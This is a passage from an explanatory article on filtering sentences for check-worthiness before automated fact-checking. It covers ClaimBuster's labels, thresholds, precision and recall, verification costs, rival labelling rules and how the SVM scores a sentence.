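# Filtering for check-worthy claims before fact-checking: ClaimBuster, thresholds and the cost of verification

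## Why fact-checking systems filter sentences first

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true. A fact-checker picks a statement from a speech, an interview or a social media post, looks for relevant data and documents, and publishes a verdict with reasons. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists have built systems that automate some or all of this work.

Most of what people say in public, such as greetings, rhetorical questions, opinions and promises, needs no checking. Many automated systems therefore start with a filter, a program that scores each sentence's check-worthiness from 0 to 1 and passes on only those above a chosen threshold. A verifier, which can be a person or a program, then finds evidence and judges whether each claim is true. ClaimBuster, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, became the model for such filters. *ContextClaim* (Li,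 Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the usual reason for filtering first, which is that retrieving evidence and verifying claims takes too many resources to do for everything at scale.

### One passage, step by step

Suppose a candidate for mayor opens a speech with these six sentences:

1. Thank you all for coming out tonight.
2. I had breakfast at the diner on Mill Street this morning.
3. This city deserves better than what it has been getting.
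4. Rents here have gone up by 40 percent since 2021.
5. My opponent voted against the housing bond.
6. Are we going to put up with four more years of that?

The system first collects text from a transcript, a feed of posts or broadcast captions and splits it into sentences. The filter then scores each sentence. For example, the sentence about rents might score 0.86, the one about the housing bond 0.79, the one about breakfast 0.20, and the other three below 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the sentences about rents and the housing bond go on to fact-checking.

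Next the system searches an archive of published fact-checks, because politicians repeat themselves and someone may already have checked the claim. In this example, a local newspaper looked up the housing bond vote last month and found that the opponent did vote against it. The system attaches that verdict to the sentence and does no further work on it. Nobody has checked the claim about rents, so the system searches the web or a database for evidence and finds the city's own statistics, which show that rents rose 22 percent. Finally, the verifier compares the claim with this evidence and returns the verdict that the evidence contradicts it.

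Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 199 papers and sorted the field's main tasks in much the same way, into claim detection, retrieval of earlier fact-checks, evidence retrieval and verification. Not every system does all four. Some have no archive of fact-checks to search, and some only score the sentences and leave the rest to journalists. In the mayor's speech, one sentence out of six passed the filter and went on to the steps that take the most work.

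### What it costs to verify a claim

Human fact-checkers spend a lot of time both finding claims and checking them. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), the main paper on ClaimBuster, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues put the time needed to research and write a typical fact-check article at about one day. According to Adair and Yang's *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (2014), staff at the American sites PolitiFact and FactCheck.org spent hours each day looking through articles, transcripts and campaign advertisements for claims to check, then hours more on each claim they chose.

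Few people are available to check claims. In *2026 census*, written for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. They work in 116 countries and 70 languages. Of the 141 organisations covered by the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025.

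Ryan's census found about 38,000 new articles in the first five months of 2025 with ClaimReview, a tag that many fact-checkers attach to their work. That is roughly 250 a day worldwide, not counting articles without the tag. Political speech arrives much faster. Hassan and colleagues counted 30,737 sentences in the transcripts of the 21 primary debates before the 2016 US presidential election. CNN and PolitiFact together published 342 verdicts on those debates, about one for every 90 sentences.

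An automated verifier takes far less than a day, but it still does a lot of work on each claim. In ClaimCheck, for example, a later system from the same university as ClaimBuster, a language model first writes search queries for the claim (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025). A search engine returns articles, and the public demo keeps the top three results. The model summarises each article separately, discards the useless ones, and merges the summaries into one analysis. If the analysis has gaps, the system searches again before the model produces a verdict and an explanation. With two queries and three articles for each, a single claim would take nine runs of the model (one to plan, six to summarise, one to merge and one to judge), even without a second search.

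All this took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre graphics processor and 79 on a consumer one. An average 2016 primary debate had about 1,460 sentences, so verifying every sentence at the faster speed would take almost 27 hours. Putta and colleagues also measured about one second per claim for GPT-4o with OpenAI's own search tool. Time is less of an obstacle at that speed, but users of a commercial service like that pay for each verification call, meaning each run of the verifier on one claim.

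Scoring a sentence takes far less time than verifying it. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that listens to conversations and checks what people say about traffic law or allergies. Its verifier takes a median of 1.84 seconds, which is fast because it consults a fixed collection of official texts and never searches the web. Its filter scores a passage of speech in 2.9 milliseconds, so it could score more than 600 passages in the time one verification call takes.

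### Factual, worth checking, true

Three questions about a sentence are easy to confuse: whether it makes a factual claim, whether that claim is worth checking, and whether it is true. A check-worthiness score addresses the first two and isn't designed to measure truth.

A factual claim is a statement about the world that evidence could support or contradict. "This city deserves better" is not one. In harder cases, the wording alone may not settle the question. Li and colleagues give the example "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now", which looks checkable because it contains names and an event, but Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters. A nurse's complaint that Lindsey Graham got a vaccine before the nurse did has much the same form, but Graham is a US senator, and evidence could show which of them was vaccinated first.

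A check-worthy claim is a factual claim whose truth the public or fact-checkers would want to know. A statement about what the candidate ate for breakfast is a factual claim that a witness could confirm, but no newspaper would check it. To create ClaimBuster's training data, Hassan and colleagues had people separate important factual claims from unimportant ones and from sentences with no factual claim. Li and colleagues prefer to ask only whether a claim is checkable, because judgments of importance vary by institution and country and change over time.

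*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018), a collaboration between academics and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, defines claim detection as finding the sentences that someone could fact-check, before anyone determines whether they are true. A sentence's score therefore doesn't indicate whether it is true. In the mayoral speech, the sentences about rents and the housing bond both scored high, but one turned out to be false and the other true. A low-scoring sentence can also be false, as the candidate's remark about eating breakfast might be.

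The names used in the literature don't show whether a filter passes every checkable sentence or only the important ones. Vykopal and colleagues list "claim detection", "check-worthy claim detection" and "factual claim detection" as labels for the same task, yet a filter for every checkable sentence passes many more sentences. About 60% of sentences were checkable in the political speeches and debates that Li and colleagues used, while only 23.5% were check-worthy in ClaimBuster's debate transcripts. The two collections differ in more than the question labellers were asked, but a filter that passes 60% of sentences can save at most 40% of the verification calls.

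### From a list for journalists to a gate for machines

The Texas group, led by the computer scientist Chengkai Li, began work on ClaimBuster in December 2014. Collaborators at Duke, Google and Stanford advised on the project, according to *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019). The group trained the scoring model on sentences from US presidential debates between 1960 and 2012. It then ran the model live during the 2016 campaign debates and posted the top-scoring sentences to a website and a Twitter account.

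Hassan and colleagues described the score as a "priority ranking" that would let fact-checkers concentrate on the top of the list and skip the rest of the transcript. They wanted ClaimBuster to grow into a complete system, and a prototype already searched for evidence through Google and the answer engine Wolfram Alpha. But they had thoroughly tested only the ranking, which was used by people. From January 2018 the Duke Reporters' Lab emailed the day's highest-scoring statements to national fact-checkers, who by August had published 11 articles on claims from those emails.

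Later systems use the score to reduce an automated verifier's workload, which changes what happens to low-scoring sentences. A journalist with a ranked list needs no fixed threshold and can stop reading when time runs out. ClaimBuster's debate page shaded high-scoring sentences darker and had a slider to set the minimum score for shading, but it showed the whole transcript, so readers could still see the low-scoring sentences. In a system like CLAIMGATE, the filter decides whether the verifier runs, and nobody sees the sentences it stops.

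### Counting what passes and what gets lost

Four proportions describe how such a filter performs. Hassan and colleagues' results for ClaimBuster, scaled to 100 sentences and rounded, illustrate all four.

| | Sent to the verifier | Stopped by the filter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check-worthy | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not check-worthy | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

- **Base rate**: the share of all sentences that are check-worthy, here 24 out of 100.
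- **Pass rate**: the share of all sentences that the filter sends to the verifier, here 22 out of 100.
- **Recall**: the share of check-worthy sentences that pass, here 16 out of 24, or 67%.
- **Precision**: the share of passed sentences that are check-worthy, here 16 out of 22, or about 73%.

The filter missed eight check-worthy claims. These numbers are mainly illustrative, because they combine a base rate from about 20,600 labelled sentences with recall and precision that the group measured on an earlier set of 8,231.

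The four proportions are tied together. The 16 sentences in the top left cell are both the base rate times the recall and the pass rate times the precision, so

pass rate = base rate × recall ÷ precision.

Any three of these figures give the fourth, and the pass rate determines how long verification takes. At ClaimCheck's 66 seconds per claim, verifying all 100 sentences would take 110 minutes, while verifying the 22 that pass takes about 24. However, the filter misses a third of the check-worthy claims.

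The base rate depends on the material, not the filter. The Texas group labelled 1,000 political tweets and found only 39 check-worthy, a base rate of about 4%. A perfect filter would avoid 96 calls in 100 on those tweets, compared with 76 in 100 on the debate sentences in the table.

The errors in the table differ greatly in their consequences. Each of the six sentences that pass wrongly triggers one verification call, which usually produces a trivial verdict that a reader can ignore, but occasionally the result is worse. Forcha and colleagues sent 50 lines that contained no claim straight to their verifier, and six received a verdict. One was a police officer's request for license and registration, which the system labelled as supported by a registration statute. Adding the filter and a second check for relevance reduced the number of verdicts from six to three, so filtering can prevent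 some meaningless verdicts as well as some expense.

When the filter rejects a claim that should be checked, the system never searches for evidence or gives a verdict, and its output doesn't distinguish that claim from a rejected greeting. An operator can estimate precision by reading the 22 sentences that passed, but estimating recall also requires reading the 78 that didn't, which is the work the filter was meant to save. The misses may also be concentrated in certain topics. In the 2016 debates, social issues made up about 9% of the claims that CNN and PolitiFact checked but only about 2% of the sentences that ClaimBuster scored highly.

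When the verifier is a person, wrong passes do more damage than the table shows. The fact-checkers who received the Duke emails had to read about 45 unusable statements to find a few good ones. Adair and colleagues report that the fact-checkers paid less attention to the emails as the 2018 elections approached, and that PolitiFact's editor tended not to open them on busy days. Good claims in unopened emails are lost, just as if the filter had rejected them. An automated verifier reads everything it receives, so a wrong pass only uses one call and occasionally produces a silly verdict.

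## Deciding which sentences count as check-worthy

Developers usually train a filter on sentences that people have already labelled, and the model learns to imitate those labels. If labellers are instructed to mark claims about voting records as unimportant, the filter will reject them, however good the model is. Building a filter therefore starts with a written rule for which sentences labellers should pass.

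### ClaimBuster's three labels

The rule behind ClaimBuster has three labels, which Hassan and colleagues illustrate with these sentences:

| Label | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | Opinions, beliefs, declarations and many questions | "You remember the last time you said that?" and "But I think it's time to talk about the future." |
| Unimportant factual | Factual claims that the public would not care to have checked | "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant." and "Next Tuesday is Election day." |
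| Check-worthy factual | Factual claims whose truth the public would want to know | "Over a million and a quarter Americans are HIV-positive." and "He voted against the first Gulf War." |

Labellers learned mostly from examples how to tell unimportant factual sentences from check-worthy ones. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) reprints some of these examples. "I was Governor of Georgia for four years" and "this is a nation of immigrants" are both unimportant. Promises are non-factual. When a sentence mixes opinion with fact, the factual part can make it check-worthy. For example, one candidate's remark that everybody understands the country is in its worst financial crisis since the Great Depression was check-worthy because of the claim about the crisis.

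### How the Texas group collected its labels

The 30 general-election debates held between 1960 and 2012 contain 28,029 sentences. The ClaimBuster team kept the 20,788 that a candidate spoke and that had at least five words. After a trial run on a crowdsourcing site produced disappointing labels, the team recruited paid labellers, mostly students, professors and journalists who followed US politics.

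Each labeller began with 30 training sentences, and the website explained the right answer after each one. It then showed one random sentence at a time. A labeller could choose a label, skip the sentence, or press a button to see the four sentences before it. Labellers pressed the button about 14% of the time.

To identify careless labellers, the group mixed in 1,032 screening sentences whose labels three experts had agreed on. About one sentence in ten came from this set, and labellers didn't know which. Each answer to a screening sentence earned points:

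- −0.2 for the same label as the experts
- 2.5 for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one, in either direction
- 0.7 for any other mistake

A labeller's quality score is the average of these points, and lower is better. Labellers who scored zero or below counted as top-quality, and only their labels decided a sentence's class.

Suppose a labeller has answered 50 screening sentences, 45 of them correctly, with four 0.7-point mistakes and one 2.5-point mistake. The score is

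(45 × −0.2 + 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 2.5) ÷ 50 = −3.7 ÷ 50 = −0.074,

which is good enough. If all five mistakes had been of the 2.5-point kind, the score would have been +0.07 and the group would have ignored this person's labels. Pay depended on the score too. On sentences of average length, with none skipped, the labeller in the example would earn about 5.6 cents a sentence and a perfect one 10 cents.

These weights make the test lenient about importance, so the screening mainly selected people who could tell a claim from an opinion. In the published data, one in six of the screening sentences shown to top-quality labellers was an unimportant claim. With that mix, someone who called every factual claim check-worthy and made no other mistake would score −0.05 and still count as top-quality.

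Of the 374 labellers, 86 qualified as top-quality, and they supplied 52,333 of the 76,552 labels. The website stopped collecting labels for a sentence once more than half of its top-quality labellers, and at least two of them, had chosen the same label. Two matching labels were enough if they came first, but if the first three top-quality labellers all chose differently, the sentence needed at least two more.

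After about 20 months, 20,617 sentences had a settled label. Of these, 66.3% were non-factual, 10.2% unimportant and 23.5% check-worthy. The published dataset adds the 2016 debates, which bring the total to 23,533 sentences with nearly the same shares. By then the group had 405 labellers, 101 of them top-quality, and had raised the number of training sentences to 40.

Labellers had the most trouble with unimportant claims. Arslan and colleagues report that 64% of the non-factual sentences and 52% of the check-worthy ones needed only two labels to settle, compared with 35% of the unimportant ones. Top-quality labellers got 5% of their screening answers wrong, most often by calling an unimportant claim check-worthy. Their true error rate is probably higher, because the researchers had selected them for doing well on those same screening sentences, and the experts had agreed on all of those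 sentences.

### Rival rules

Like Li and colleagues, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left importance out of their labels, because they considered it an editorial judgement that changes with the news. Claims about the EU, for instance, mattered much more in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Their volunteers sorted sentences from political television into seven types. The researchers then counted four types as claims (quantities, correlation or causation, laws or rules, and predictions) and three as non-claims (personal experience, other claims, and sentences with no claim).

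The scheme excludes personal experience because public information can rarely confirm a statement like "I can't save for a deposit". It also excludes the "other" type, which includes voting records, quotations and opinion polls, because labellers often confused it with sentences that contained no claim and because Full Fact wrote about such claims less often. The second reason is a judgement about what is worth checking, so importance still influenced the choice of types. Under this scheme, "He voted against the first Gulf War" doesn't count as a claim, although ClaimBuster uses it as an example of a check-worthy sentence.

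CheckThat!, a long-running series of research competitions, has asked labellers several separate questions. In the version in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (2020), they decide whether a tweet contains a verifiable factual claim, how likely it is to be false, whether it interests the public and whether it could do harm. With those answers in mind, they decide whether a professional fact-checker should verify it. The instructions in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) add that a claim probably doesn't need a professional if a very simple web search would settle it. This exception saves fact-checkers' time, but it makes little sense for an automated verifier, which needs fewer resources to check such claims than most others.

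Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, offer a checklist for a dataset of 123,722 texts in 16 languages. A claim is check-worthy if it meets at least one of four criteria:

- **significance** for policy, health, safety or society
- **controversy**
- **impact** on opinions or behaviour
- an influential **source**

A claim generally isn't check-worthy if it is subjective, trivial, common knowledge or without consequences. The same claim can also meet criteria for being check-worthy, and the definition doesn't specify which criteria take priority. Many labels were also based on where the text came from, not on anyone applying these criteria. The dataset counts fact-checking articles as check-worthy by definition and Wikipedia sentences as not check-worthy, on the grounds that Wikipedia is common knowledge. A model trained on the formal half of this data could do well just by recognising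 an encyclopaedic style.

Fact-checkers often start by considering the harm a claim could do. Full Fact (2025) explains that its staff weigh a claim's prominence, how often people repeat it, its significance and the damage it might do. They would usually choose to check an error by the prime minister on national radio over one by a councillor on local radio.

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a procedure for assessing a claim's potential harm that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. They ask whether the claim would leave believers with a substantially false picture, whether enough people believe it to cause a specific harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One was enough for the armed attack on a Washington restaurant over the "Pizzagate"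 conspiracy theory, but a boycott that hurts a large company takes thousands.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, applies this model to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content. It rates 94 as substantially false or misleading, but only 46 as having real potential for a specific harm. A harm rule can therefore shorten a list of false claims considerably, but it is hard to use in a filter because someone must first establish that a claim is false. The sentence also doesn't show how far the claim has spread or how many people believe it. A developer could give the filter the speaker's name as a clue to prominence, but Konstantinovskiy and colleagues ruled that out to keep Full Fact impartial.

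Dataset builders can also skip the written rule and label as check-worthy whatever fact-checkers chose to check. An early CheckThat! dataset did this with FactCheck.org's selections from the 2016 debates, and Arslan and colleagues object that the labels may then reflect one organisation's bias. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) warns against relying on past selections because fact-checkers lack the time to check many claims that deserve it. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) gives the example of Donald Trump's statement "Unemployment claims have hit a 45-year low", which is labelled "not check-worthy" in CheckThat! data. Choosing a different organisation would change the labels because fact-checkers differ in how they select claims, as *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) found.

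### The same three sentences under each rule

To show how much the choice of rule matters, the entries below apply each rule to two sentences from the mayoral candidate's speech and a new one, "My daughter fell ill the day after her measles vaccination." The entries are based on the wording of each rule, and real labellers might decide some of them differently.

| Rule | Rents have gone up 40 percent since 2021 | My opponent voted against the housing bond | My daughter fell ill after her vaccination |
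|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Check-worthy | Check-worthy | Probably unimportant |
| Full Fact's claim types | Claim (quantity) | Not counted (voting record) | Not counted (personal experience) |
| CheckThat! questions | Check | Probably skip, since a quick search settles it | Check, since it may do harm |
| MultiCW checklist | Check-worthy (significance) | Check-worthy (impact) | Unclear, since it concerns health but is one person's experience |
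| Harm model | Low priority unless many voters believe it | No, because it is true | High priority if it spreads |

The rules give the most similar results for the sentence about rents. They differ on the housing bond, which the harm model can exclude only because a newspaper has already looked up the vote. They differ most on the vaccination sentence. It may be true, though no public record would confirm it, and listeners could take it as evidence that the vaccine is dangerous. The harm model counts a true statement that creates a false picture in this way as substantially false, whereas a filter trained on Full Fact's claim types would learn to screen it out.

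### How far labellers agree

Even with a fixed rule, trained people often label the same sentence differently. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha or, for pairs of labellers, Cohen's kappa. A score of 1 on either scale means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In two recent projects, small teams applied versions of ClaimBuster's three labels. For *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) had three experts label 1,615 claims from posts on a white supremacist forum. For *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) tested three linguists on sentences from the Israeli parliament. The table compares their results with those of Full Fact's 80 volunteers.

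| Study | Choice the labellers made | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | Seven claim types | alpha 0.46 |
| | Claim or not, with four types as claims | alpha 0.53 |
| | Claim or not, with only quantities as claims | alpha 0.70 |
| Ocampo and colleagues | Three ClaimBuster labels | alpha 0.54 |
| | Check-worthy or not | alpha 0.57 |
| Goldin and colleagues | Three ClaimBuster-style labels | mean kappa 0.58 |

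Ocampo and colleagues' three experts all gave the same label to 52% of the claims. In the Israeli study the figure was 57%, and that was on the easier sentences. The researchers had set aside 35 of their 100 test sentences because the linguists disagreed about which claims those sentences contained. At least one trained person disagreed with the others on close to half the material, so a filter's answer isn't always wrong when it differs from the official label.

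Labellers do not seem to agree much more when importance is left out of the rule, so it may not be their main source of disagreement. Full Fact's volunteers reached an agreement score of 0.53 on a rule without importance, and Ocampo and colleagues' experts reached 0.57 on a rule with it. The comparison is rough, since the texts and the labellers' training were so different. But the volunteers disagreed most often, by far, over whether a sentence belonged under "other claims" or contained no claim at all, so deciding what counts as a claim is hard in itself. They reached 0.70 only when quantities alone counted as claims. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues rejected that version because it would have missed too many claims that fact-checkers wanted.

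### Whose interest counts

ClaimBuster's rule refers to what "the general public" would want to know, but 85% of its top-quality labellers were students. Critics object that people differ on what is important, so a filter trained on one group's answers will neglect what matters to others. Fact-checkers also differ on what is worth checking. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024), a design study with professionals, describes check-worthiness as "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal".

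Fact-checkers who choose claims by majority interest can overlook harm to minorities, even when they apply the rule honestly. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the example of the American site Snopes, which before 2023 said it wrote about whatever the most readers were asking about. A false rumour that circulates only among recent immigrants would rarely be chosen this way, however much it harmed them.

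Neumann and colleagues had American crowd workers rate 160 claims on four questions: how urgently fact-checkers should look at the claim, how much it interests the public, how likely it is to harm some groups more than others, and how true it seems. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) treats each of these questions as a separate definition of check-worthiness.

As in earlier surveys, men and women rated harm to groups differently on some topics and almost the same on others. The researchers also put the group harm question to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model's ratings were closer to the men's, particularly on divisive topics. A developer who replaces human labellers with a language model could therefore build in one group's view without noticing. But the human evidence is thin, since it comes from 27 workers and men supplied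 about two-thirds of the ratings.

Recruiting a more varied group of labellers may not be enough to stop check-worthiness models from favouring majority communities. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated the spread of true and false claims through a network of Twitter followers whose communities cared about different topics. They then trained check-worthiness models on data that represented communities either in proportion to their size or equally. Both methods could still produce models that mostly benefited the majority communities. The gap narrowed when the simulated fact-checkers also considered diversity when choosing which of the model's suggestions to follow. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how large the problem is on a real platform.

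The filter could select claims only by whether they can be checked, leaving editors to decide which ones are important. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues argued for this, and Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of factual claims based only on verifiability. Editors would see the claims they turned down, and they could explain their choices and change them when the news changes, without retraining a model.

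Full Fact's monitoring tools now process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. About 17% of the sentences in Konstantinovskiy and colleagues' television transcripts were claims, and at that rate editors would face more than 55,000 claims a day, too many to check. Full Fact has since put a judgement of importance back into its software. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), its tools label each claim's type, score how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time, and list the top claims by topic each morning. Staff can still search everything the tools collect, including claims with low scores.

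Many automated pipelines have no editor, so every claim that passes the filter goes to the verifier. Ignoring importance then adds verification calls, and we can estimate how many from ClaimBuster's published labels. About 24 of every 100 debate sentences are check-worthy, and including the unimportant claims brings the total to 34. With a perfect filter, the checkability rule would therefore add about ten calls per 100 sentences, an increase of 44%. A developer with a cheap verifier might well accept that to avoid deciding whose interests count. The increase would probably be larger for everyday conversation, where unimportant claims, such as those about breakfast or the weather, are much more common than in presidential debates.

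## How ClaimBuster scores a sentence

ClaimBuster's scoring model learns from the labelled debate sentences. The 2017 version, which Hassan and colleagues describe in full, converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. It uses no neural network, so a reader can follow the whole calculation.

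### Turning a sentence into numbers

The paper's worked example begins "When President Bush came into office, we had a budget surplus". The second half of the sentence reads "the national debt was a little over five trillion". The system extracts five kinds of features, meaning measurable properties that the model can use:

| Feature | What the system records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A weight for each of 6,549 word stems | Weights for "budget", "surplus", "debt" and so on |
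| Parts of speech | A count for each of 43 grammatical tags | Three past-tense verbs (came, had, was), two numbers (five, trillion) |
| Entity types | A count for each of 26 types of named thing | One person (Bush) |
| Length | The number of words | 21 |
| Sentiment | A score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | −0.846 |

ClaimBuster first drops very common words such as "the" and reduces the rest to stems, so that "taxes" and "taxed" count as the same word. It then weights each word with a standard method called tf-idf, which multiplies the number of times the word occurs in the sentence by a measure of how rare it is in the whole collection, so rare words have more influence on the result. In its simplest version, this measure is the natural logarithm of N ÷ n, where N is the number of sentences and n is the number that contain the word. Among 8,231 sentences, a word that occurs in 80 would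 get 4.6 and a word that occurs in 2,000 would get 1.4.

The full list has about 6,600 entries, nearly all of them words, and most are zero for any one sentence. It doesn't record word order, so "Iraq attacked Kuwait" and "Kuwait attacked Iraq" produce the same numbers. That does little harm here, since both are equally worth checking. A bigger problem is that the model never gets the preceding sentences, which labellers could ask to see.

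### Why past-tense verbs and numbers stand out

To find the most useful features, the group trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The group then measured how much each feature helped the trees separate the three classes of sentence. The count of past-tense verbs helped most, followed by the count of numbers.

Past-tense verbs and numbers both make sense as signals given the labelling rule. Past-tense verbs often describe events, such as a vote or a rise in spending, that may have left records a fact-checker can look up, whereas promises, which the rule treats as non-factual, are usually about the future. Fact-checkers can compare numbers with official statistics. Hassan and colleagues found a number in 45% of check-worthy sentences but only 6% of non-factual ones.

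Of 100 typical debate sentences, about 24 are check-worthy and 66 are non-factual. About 11 of the check-worthy sentences and 4 of the non-factual ones contain a number. Excluding unimportant claims, a sentence with a number is check-worthy about 73% of the time, compared with 17% for a sentence without one. But a filter that selected only sentences with numbers would miss more than half of the check-worthy claims, including "He voted against the first Gulf War."

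Neither a past-tense verb nor a number shows that a claim is important. "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant" has both, and the ClaimBuster group gives it as an example of a claim that nobody needs to check.

Sentiment is harder to interpret. On a poster about the same system, Hassan and colleagues break down a candidate's remark that the legislature in his state was 87 percent Democrat. The remark has a sentiment score of 0.032, which is almost neutral, while the budget sentence scores −0.846, even though both make factual claims about the past and include a number.

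### From features to a score

ClaimBuster combines these features using a support vector machine (SVM), which represents each sentence as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The SVM is trained to find a flat boundary with the check-worthy sentences on one side, all the others on the other, and the widest possible gap around it. Real sentences never separate perfectly, so training allows some on the wrong side but adds a penalty for each.

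For a flat boundary, the calculation for a new sentence x is a weighted sum:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the sentence's features, the w's are the weights the model learned for them, and b is a constant. If f(x) is positive, the sentence is on the check-worthy side of the boundary, and a larger value means it is further from the boundary.

The group hasn't published the weights for the budget sentence, so the following ones are invented. Suppose each past-tense verb adds 0.2, each number adds 0.4, the words together add 0.7, everything else subtracts 0.1, and the constant is −1.1. Then

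f(x) = 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 1.1 = 0.9.

This total isn't a probability and has no upper limit. Hassan and colleagues convert it with Platt scaling, a method that John Platt published in 1999:

score(x) = P(check-worthy | x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A·f(x) + B))

P(check-worthy | x) is the probability that a sentence is check-worthy given its features. The numbers A and B are chosen so that these probabilities fit a set of labelled sentences as well as possible. Ideally, the SVM did not train on these sentences, because its totals for training sentences tend to be too extreme. A is normally negative, so the score rises with f(x). With A = −2 and B = 0.3, the budget sentence would score 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

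Platt scaling doesn't change the order of a journalist's ranked list, since a higher total always gives a higher score. The scaling does matter for a filter with a fixed threshold, because it determines which sentences score above 0.5. In this example, a sentence exactly on the SVM's boundary, where f(x) = 0, would score 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 is slightly stricter than that boundary.

### Results on the debate sentences

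Hassan and colleagues tested their models on the 8,231 sentences that had labels at the time, using four-fold cross-validation. They divided the sentences into four parts, trained a model on three, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once.

They compared the SVM with a random forest and with naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. These are the results with words, parts of speech and entity types as features:

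| Algorithm | Precision, check-worthy | Recall, check-worthy | Recall, unimportant | Recall, non-factual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM | 0.723 | 0.670 | 0.240 | 0.925 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.791 | 0.455 | 0.000 | 0.976 |
| Random forest | 0.665 | 0.298 | 0.008 | 0.964 |

The SVM performed best overall, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.67 on check-worthy sentences. Naive Bayes was more precise but missed more than half of the check-worthy sentences, and the random forest missed 70%.

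All three classifiers did badly on unimportant factual claims. The SVM recognised only 24% of them, and it was right 43% of the time when it applied that label. Hassan and colleagues attribute this to the class itself, which lies between the other two and is the most ambiguous. Some of these mistakes are harmless in a filter, such as labelling an unimportant claim non-factual, because the filter removes both classes.

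These figures come from models that chose among three labels, whereas the check-worthiness score comes from a model with two classes, check-worthy and everything else. The recall of 0.67 is a reasonable guide to the scorer's quality, but it isn't the recall a developer would get by setting the threshold at 0.5.

Adding more features or more data hardly helped the SVM. Adding parts of speech and entity types to the word features raised its recall only from 0.667 to 0.670, probably because the words already carry much of the same information. "Trillion", for example, is both a word and a number. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 20,000 sentences, Naive Bayes kept improving, but the SVM stayed about the same. Several thousand labelled sentences were apparently enough for this kind of model, and further progress would have to come from a better model.

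### A good top of the list can hide many missed claims

ClaimBuster looks much better when judged as a ranking. Hassan and colleagues sorted the sentences by score and measured the precision of the top 10, the top 25 and so on. Their table gives 0.943 for the top 100, but their text gives 0.96. Precision for a single list of 100 sentences is always a multiple of 0.01, so they probably got 0.943 by averaging the results from the four test parts.

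If so, we can also estimate recall. Each part had about 2,058 sentences, and at the full dataset's base rate of 23.5%, about 484 of them would be check-worthy. The last two columns below are based on these assumptions.

| Sentences taken from the top | Precision | Check-worthy sentences found | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.000 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 49 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.943 | 94 | 19% |
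| 200 | 0.916 | 183 | 38% |
| 300 | 0.848 | 254 | 53% |
| 400 | 0.764 | 306 | 63% |
| 500 | 0.679 | 340 | 70% |

Almost all of the 100 top-scoring sentences are check-worthy, but they include less than a fifth of the 484 check-worthy sentences. Even a perfect ranking could put only 21% of them in the top 100. Precision at the top depends on the easiest cases, such as sentences full of statistics and past-tense verbs. The claims a filter misses are further down, with middling scores.

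The estimates agree well with the results for the three-label SVM. At a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.72, the SVM would pass about 450 sentences from each part, and the precision in the table for a list of that length is between 0.68 and 0.76.

The share of check-worthy sentences also falls faster than the precision column shows, because each figure in that column averages over all the sentences down to that point. Between places 401 and 500, only about 34 of the 100 sentences are check-worthy. Below place 500, the remaining 144 check-worthy sentences are spread among more than 1,550, or about one in eleven. A journalist with time to check ten claims can ignore these lower-ranked sentences, but an automated pipeline that is supposed to catch most false claims has to include them.

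### Why detecting opinions is not enough

Researchers had been building programs to separate subjective sentences from objective ones since at least the early 2000s. If such a program could remove opinions, collecting new labels might be unnecessary. Hassan and colleagues tested this by running two classifiers from the OpinionFinder package on the 1,032 expert-labelled screening sentences.

The first classifier labels every sentence either subjective or objective:

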